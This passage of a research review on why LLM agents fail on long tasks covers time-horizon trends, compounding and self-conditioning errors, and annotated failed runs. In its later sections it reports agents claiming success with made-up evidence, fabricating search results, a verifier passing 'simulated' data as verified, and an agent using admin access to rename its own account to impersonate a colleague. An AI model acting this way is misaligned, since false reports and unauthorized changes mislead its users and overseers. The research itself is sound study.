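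*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

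Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but much of it probably reflects the difference between real work and METR's tasks, which METR describes as cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

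### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The formula *p*ⁿ also applies when *n* counts minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this rule fitted Kwa and colleagues' data reasonably well. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 71 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of two-hour tasks.

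Ord abandoned the rule in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* for how the failure rate changes with length. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original rule. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Adding a parameter never worsens a curve's fit, but *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found *k* to be significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord. The models' values clustered around 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. The table shows the success rates these values imply.

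| Task length | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Assuming a constant error rate therefore makes agents look too reliable on short tasks and too unreliable on long ones. The difference is greatest when users need near-certainty. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the longest task it can complete 99 per cent of the time is 1.7 minutes with a constant rate (*k* = 1) and about six seconds at *k* = 0.6. METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord considers these high-reliability horizons very uncertain.

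An agent's failure rate can fall even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and some tasks suit a model better than others. Suppose an agent has 99.9 per cent step accuracy on half its tasks and 95 per cent on the other half. It completes 79 per cent of ten-step tasks and 46 per cent of 100-step tasks. A single error rate fitted to the ten-step result would predict only 10 per cent at 100 steps, although the error rate within each group never changes.

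METR's data show this kind of mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only about one task in 64. Success here depends much more on whether the model can do the particular task than on random slips along the way.

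The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many chances there are to fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

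### Testing the formula on agent runs

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. The formula predicts this, but so would any model in which long tasks are simply harder. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on how success changes with task length.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 to 120 minutes) and very long (over two hours). They call the success rates plotted across these groups a reliability decay curve. In the ReAct harness, the average success rate was 76.3 per cent on short tasks, 59.8 per cent on medium, 50.5 per cent on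 long and 52.1 per cent on very long.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the formula predicts, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so they predict its success rate by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted rate was 33.0 per cent and the actual rate was 22.2 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for all ten models.

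| Model | Short tasks (%) | Long tasks, predicted (%) | Long tasks, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
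| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, because raising the short-task rate to the fourth power magnifies an error of a few points. Mistral 24B is the clear exception, scoring more than twice its prediction. The medium tasks give the authors' conclusion more support, because six models scored below the prediction. Mistral Nemo, for example, scored 12.1 per cent against a predicted 28.6.

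The factor of four is the weak point of this test. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. Between short and very long tasks, partial-credit scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document work, but from 0.90 to 0.44 for software. The number of steps explains that pattern better than human time does. But the harness also cut off any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which would make longer tasks fail even if the agent made no mistakes.

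Another of their results suggests that long tasks are harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1 per cent of short runs and 25 per cent of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues treat this as a sign of compounding errors, but a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate them, so a harder start is at least as likely an explanation.

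Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Nine models worked on artificial tasks with up to 32 dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date, and a program checked every answer. Of the three curve shapes tested, geometric decay, the shape of *p*ⁿ, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight combinations, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply.

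Such drops are clear in the task most like an agent's work. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one, so it couldn't plan the route in advance.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

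Qwen2.5-72B scored 87 per cent at eight links but 13 per cent at 16, where a constant error rate would have given 76 per cent. Across the long runs in the study, step accuracy fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. A constant *p* therefore describes these runs poorly, even where a geometric curve fits the final scores. Mittal's forecasts for popular benchmarks are also unreliable. They give 42 per cent success over eight steps from an average step accuracy of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 per cent. None of the nine models was a leading model in September 2026, so the results don't show where today's best agents would begin to fail.

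Ordinary studies of agents often offer compounding as an explanation that nobody has tested. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of turning a question about a program's code into a query for Joern, a code-analysis tool. In one design, the model filled in a fixed form and ordinary software wrote the query. In another, the model used a ReAct-style loop with five tools. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the right result in 58.3 per cent of trials and the loop in 25.0 per cent, even though the loop used about eight times as many tokens.

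Narasimhan suggests that errors compound across the loop, since four tool calls at 90 per cent accuracy all succeed only 66 per cent of the time. The direction of the result fits, but the observed score was 25 per cent, far below 66. Four calls would need an accuracy of about 71 per cent each to produce that score, and the study didn't measure the accuracy of individual calls. The loop also differed from the form in ways unrelated to its length. It had to write up its findings as text, which the scoring compared with the raw output of a correct query, so an agent could find the right code and still lose the point in its final answer.

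## How a model's own mistakes make later mistakes more likely

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that the steps of a task are independent, but each output of an agent becomes part of the input to its next step. A later step can therefore rely on a false statement from an earlier one. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that Microsoft owns Instagram may then compare the wrong companies.

A mistake can also lead to later mistakes in steps that don't depend on it. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. This effect is called self-conditioning. Correcting a wrong fact does not necessarily remove it, so it helps to measure self-conditioning separately from the errors caused by relying on wrong facts.

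### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues isolated this tendency with a version of their adding task spread over many turns. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. The named words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so the model can only make mistakes in execution.

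Suppose "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the first two running totals should be 88 and 57. If the model answers 67 in the second turn and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, then turn accuracy counts an answer of 3 as correct, because 67 − 64 = 3. Turn accuracy therefore counts the original mistake only once, even if the model carries the wrong total forward. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

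All except the smallest models were almost always right in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent task accuracy within 15 turns. The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly when they did only that, so the difficulty lay in also keeping the total up to date. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so *p* was not constant.

The longer context alone might have caused that fall. To test this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers.

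Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still affected them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is the downside of models' useful ability to learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, because their own wrong answers look like more examples.

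### Why thinking helped

All of those models answered without reasoning first. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 was about the same at every error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is the most important limit on the finding, since most leading agents now use thinking models.

Two explanations have been proposed. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The protection may instead come from the harness, which removed reasoning from earlier turns from the context, so the models worked on each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

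Their other tests don't settle which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, and kept their earlier reasoning in the context, still conditioned on errors, but they differed from the Qwen3 models in both training and history. Removing old turns also helped Gemma 3 12B, which did not use thinking. It kept going for longer when its context held only its most recent turns, and it did better the shorter the window was. Removing old turns suits a running sum, where each total depends only on the one before, but a coding agent may need a decision it made a hundred steps earlier.

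Later work makes removing old reasoning look less important. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had an agent move unlocked files into an archive while a background job kept switching locks on and off. The job reported which file it had changed but not whether the file was locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. With reasoning before each command, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, whether or not the earlier reasoning stayed in the context. But in episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

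Agents now often keep their old reasoning, as OpenAI advises, and this seems to help them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports worse results on agent benchmarks when the harness removed earlier reasoning, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) finds a gain of 2 to 5 per cent from keeping it on multi-turn tool calling. Neither study filled the old reasoning with errors, so removing it might still protect a model whose earlier reasoning is bad. Fresh reasoning at each step appears to provide most of the benefit.

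The explanation based on training has some indirect support. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models by imitation to fix mistakes that researchers had inserted into reasoning. The models learned to fix those mistakes but not the ones they made themselves.

### Wrong answers that a model goes on to defend

Researchers have studied wrong facts in the context for longer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions are hard to answer without working them out first, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" over 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT answered about 40 per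 cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17 per cent correctly.

The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false claims as false when asked this way, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models had made the claims they identified to fit an answer already in the context, even though they could tell the claims were false. The questions were chosen to cause such errors, so the figures don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

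Telling the models to think step by step moved the answer to the end and removed most of the errors. The models answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates were at most 10 per cent on primes and 30 per cent on flights. But in about 95 per cent of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports the same kind of error in newer reasoning models, which state facts wrongly partway through their reasoning but correctly elsewhere.

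*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures how strongly one false claim predicts the next in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was more accurate overall. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the smallest model. Multiplying by the two factors gives rates after an unsupported claim of about 50 per cent for the larger model and 80 per cent for the smallest. Larger models thus make fewer false claims, but a false claim from a larger model is a stronger sign that the next will also be false.

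### Thinking models given a wrong solution

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that thinking does not fully protect models from mistakes already in their context. They gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect solutions and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

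| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

The Qwen3 models had stayed accurate despite a history of wrong totals in the running sum, but they lost around half their accuracy when the context contained a wrong solution. This is probably because a wrong total is only a number, and the model can add up the values again, while a wrong solution contains plausible reasoning about the problem the model has to solve. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In the Game of 24, their new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were.

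GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less. Across four sets of contest problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score by at most about six points, and on one set GPT-5 scored a point higher. Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, so the experiment tests how bad reasoning affects a model more than how a model responds to its own errors. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, and its accuracy fell with each round. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved its accuracy.

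### Mistakes in an agent's history

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents, whose histories contain actions and error messages as well as answers. They read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and estimate that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 48 per cent of the failures on ALFWorld, 33 per cent on WebShop and 20 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools. These estimates are subjective and cover only failed runs. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, even if its earlier errors have no effect.

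The same problem affects any simple comparison of runs with and without errors. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B won 40.1 per cent of ALFWorld games when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7 per cent when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 per cent of the text. Hard games cause both errors and defeats, so they also ran an experiment in which they stopped games partway through and inserted either failed actions that left the game unchanged or neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

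| Turns inserted | Failed, a quarter of the way in | Neutral, a quarter of the way in | Failed, halfway in | Neutral, halfway in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Inserting failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text. With three turns inserted, about two thirds of the loss came from the extra length alone. Errors therefore reduced performance in this game, but by much less than the 33-point gap between natural runs, even considering that three failed turns are milder than a history made up largely of failures.

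*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports a far larger effect. If attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks were independent, agents should solve 98.6 per cent of the tasks within three tries, but they solve only 81.2 per cent. Yang attributes the gap to a step error rate that is 7.1 times higher when a failed attempt stays in the context. Differences in task difficulty could produce the same gap.

Copying explains part of the repetition, at least in very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and measured how likely each was to choose a tool call again after seeing it fail. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, whatever the error message said. Deleting the attempt led to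 the largest number of exact repeats, because it restored the context that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

An agent's mistake can also change the world outside its context, and cleaning up the agent's history may then do harm. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had just entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event. The wrong value stayed in the plan, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over with one of four versions of the history. The table gives the share of the next few entries that were correct.

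| History given to the new model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With a note containing no useful information | 50.6% |
| With a note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but only the honest one helped. According to the rewritten history, the entry was already done, so the new model had little reason to return to it. Most of the gain from the honest note was on the entry it named, as expected, since the note supplied the answer. In a second test, task success was 45 per cent when a message correctly reported that a database change had failed, and 28 per cent when the message falsely reported that it had succeeded.

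A history that includes a repaired error may even be useful. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5 per cent of later errors of a different type. Some of this difference must arise because certain types of error are always easy to fix.

### Drifting from the usual path

An agent can also go wrong without making an obvious error. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks, with three runs per model on each task. In 22.5 per cent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing the runs within each of these pairs holds the model and the difficulty of the task constant.

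For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A run's closeness to the path is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the total number of different tools in the two. If the usual tools are search, read, write and email, and an agent uses search, read, write and calendar, it shares three of the five tools and scores 0.6.

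Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee found no reliable difference in the first half of the runs and a clear one only near the end. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1 per cent. Lee concludes that agents fail through gradual, self-reinforcing drift rather than one bad early decision.

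The data are compatible with that account but do not establish it. A gap that appears late could result from failure, since an agent whose usual tools aren't working may try others. Unusual calls would also cluster without any mistake, because an agent that opens an unfamiliar application often needs several calls to use it. The clustering was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7). The measure ignores what the agent asks each tool to do, so an agent that searches for the wrong company with the right tool still counts as being on the path.

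Lee estimates that if the third of runs furthest from the usual path were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. Lee did not carry out the restarts, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as successful runs do.

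## Where errors begin in failed runs, and whether agents notice them

Lee found that the tools an agent uses in successful and failed runs of the same model differ clearly only near the end of the run. Researchers who read what the agent wrote and did at each step usually place the damaging mistake much earlier. Both findings can be right, because an agent can keep calling the usual tools long after it gets a fact wrong.

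In controlled experiments, researchers insert the mistakes and know where they are. In ordinary runs, someone has to find the mistakes afterwards, and the results depend on who reads the runs and which runs they read.

### When the decisive error comes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench. They combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three harnesses, and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations had attempted. This gave 1,794 usable runs with more than 63,000 steps, and 1,184 of the runs failed. In each failed run, annotators marked three points:

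- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure, judged with the whole run in view. It need not be the agent's first mistake, since the agent may have repaired earlier ones.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign is the step at which an error message or a check showed that something was wrong.

| Event in a failed run | Median step |
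|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a single run was one step, shorter than the difference between their median positions. In 39 per cent of failed runs the agent had no steps left to repair the error, and in 20 per cent it had more than ten.

One run with GPT-5 shows how an error can stay hidden. The agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it, and the command printed nothing. A successful move also prints nothing, so the agent assumed it was in the right folder. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong place without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository and got an error because the folder wasn't a repository.

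The median can be early even if every step is equally risky. If an agent had a constant one-in-twelve chance of a decisive error at each step, the error would come at step 12 on average and by step 8 in half the runs. Zhao and colleagues observed a mean of 11.9 and a median of 7. The match is rough, since the runs differ in length and all failed, but it suggests the timing needs no special explanation.

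The step numbers also depend on the annotation. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and settled every label. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94), but working from the same draft may have pushed them towards the same answers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' labels of the first mistake with human labels, and Opus 4.6 picked the same step as the people in only 24.6 per cent of failed Terminal-Bench runs.

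Lock-in is also judged in hindsight, and nobody tested whether a different agent taking over at that step could still have completed the task. The models are old too. They passed 19 to 45 per cent of the tasks, whereas the best agents now pass over 80 per cent of a later version of the benchmark.

### Acting on a false belief

Zhao and colleagues also classified each decisive error by its cause. In the largest group, which they call epistemic, the agent had the information it needed or could easily have obtained it.

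| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lacked the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Had a sound approach but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
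| Other | 0.6% |

The first five rows make up the epistemic group, at 57.9 per cent. It was the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with a share that ranged from 44 to 80 per cent.

In one of these runs, the agent had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, but got an error because `sudo` could not be found. The agent then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same error. It concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built everything in its own home folder.

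The agent was wrong, and the error message was evidence against its conclusion. In a command joined by `&&`, the second half runs only if the first half succeeds. The error came from the second half, so the first half had already created the folder. Also, the agent's home folder was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator account.

Someone could reasonably label this case missing knowledge, since an expert would have understood the message. The line between a false assumption and missing knowledge is therefore less clear than the percentages make it seem. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to make such labels more consistent by having a judge first answer yes-or-no questions, including whether all the required information was available at that step.

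Other evidence also suggests that agents often have the information they need and fail to use it. *Aegis* (2025) found that this kind of error accounted for 75 per cent of GPT-4.1's failures on airline tasks, 88 per cent on retail tasks, 60 per cent on file-system tasks and 33 per cent on customer-records tasks. When the model was given a failed operation without the rest of the history, it consistently got the operation right, so the surrounding text had interfered.

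### What agents do after the decisive error

Few agents stop once a run can no longer succeed. Zhao and colleagues grouped the failed runs by the agent's main behaviour after lock-in and measured each behaviour's share of the wasted work.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
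| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. They had detected that something was wrong and kept trying sensible fixes, but had misdiagnosed the cause. Zhao and colleagues found made-up evidence in 26 per cent of failed runs, including runs in which it was not the main behaviour. In 84 per cent of those cases it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure. A claim of success late in a run therefore deserves an independent check.

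A step-by-step example comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace one of its released runs:

1. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository through the company chat. It then had to copy the repository and start a server. It logged into the chat as an administrator.
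2. Instead of searching the staff directory for Alex, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
3. It wrote a question addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague.
4. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

Waiting could not correct the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, because the agent would have received no reply whether Alex was busy or had never received the question. Two earlier observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not act on them. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything in the company's systems. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its history would not have restored the account's name.

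### Evidence that no agent used

Wang, Wen and colleagues then looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together by exchanging messages. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures in which people have marked the decisive step. The tasks were mostly research questions, with some programming.

For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault came a median of 18 per cent of the way through. Of all 95 faults, 42 per cent were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26 per cent were fabrications, such as a result for a search the agent never made.

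In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, an agent had this evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together these make up 88 per cent of the 68. In one of the 19, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

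Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged something in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of the responses removed part of the false belief, and none removed all of it.

A new plan can repeat the original error because the planner writes it from the same context. Suppose an agent believes that Microsoft owns Instagram and is looking for the parent company's headcount. Its first search fails, so it replans and looks in Microsoft's annual report instead. The new plan still depends on the wrong owner. To recover, the agent has to question its belief about who owns Instagram and look it up again.

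Restoring an earlier state may not help if the saved state already contains the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

However, the finding that no response worked follows partly from how the researchers selected faults. They looked for the fault that reached the final failure, which ruled out any error the agents had fully repaired. In 11 Who&When runs, for example, the researchers placed the fault later than the human annotators had, mostly because the agents later fixed the error that the annotators had marked as decisive.

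A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the annotations by hand. In the 88 Who&When runs, Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 and came within one step of it in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan. An annotator that knows how a run ended may find contradictions more easily than the agent could during the run.

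Some agents had no chance to recover because their runs crashed. In 16 of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text scan of the full collection traced such endings to the model provider's content filter, which had blocked a call by the lead agent and crashed the run. People had attributed most of these failures to a different agent.

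If a false belief does drive a failure, correcting it where it first appears should help more than fixing later steps. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures* (2025) tested this idea and released 200 annotated failed runs, 100 from ALFWorld, 50 from WebShop and 50 from GAIA. The paper sorts errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system problems. Its method finds the root error and gives the agent feedback about it.

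*AgentDebug*, the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference, reports that this feedback raised task success by a relative 26 per cent, which would, for example, lift a success rate of 40 per cent to about 50. Part of the gain may come from having another attempt at the task, so the result alone doesn't show that the root step was the best place to intervene.

### Whether longer tasks fail differently

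Planning and memory might become the main problems as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, and 1,995 of the 3,132 runs failed.

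Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which varied between domains. On the robot tasks, the GPT model's success rate was 93 per cent at the shortest level, then 41, 26 and 7 per cent as tasks got longer. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen.

Their published breakdowns don't establish that shift, because they divide the failures by domain and by model but not by task length. Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 64.9 per cent of the GPT model's failures and 46.5 per cent of Claude's. Running out of memory for earlier information accounted for 18.3 per cent of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2 per cent of Claude's, so it depends heavily on the model.

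The labels are also less certain than the main agreement figure suggests. The judging model agreed closely with one person on 40 runs (kappa 0.84), but two people agreed less closely with each other (0.61).

Of the seven categories, history error accumulation is the closest to compounding. It accounted for 0.1 per cent of failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. These figures may understate compounding, because each failure in the charts appears to have a single label. A bad plan whose effects built up over many steps would probably count as a planning error.

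Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence of a change within runs. They used a language model to separate fresh errors from consequences of earlier ones in 6,967 mistakes that people had marked. Fresh errors made up 58 per cent of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39 per cent in the last third. About 69 per cent of reasoning errors were fresh, compared with 35 per cent of faulty actions such as invalid commands. A list of an agent's most common mistakes will therefore include many consequences of earlier errors, and developers who rely on it may fix the wrong thing.

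### How often agents recover

The 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues read and the 200 runs in the 2025 project were all failures. These samples can show where failed runs went wrong, but not how often runs with the same early errors succeed. If most agents that make a wrong assumption at step 7 correct it by step 10, those runs pass and are left out of the samples.

Let *s* be the share of all runs that succeed, *a* the share of successful runs that contain an error, and *b* the share of failed runs that contain one. The probability that a run with an error still succeeds is

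P(success | error) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

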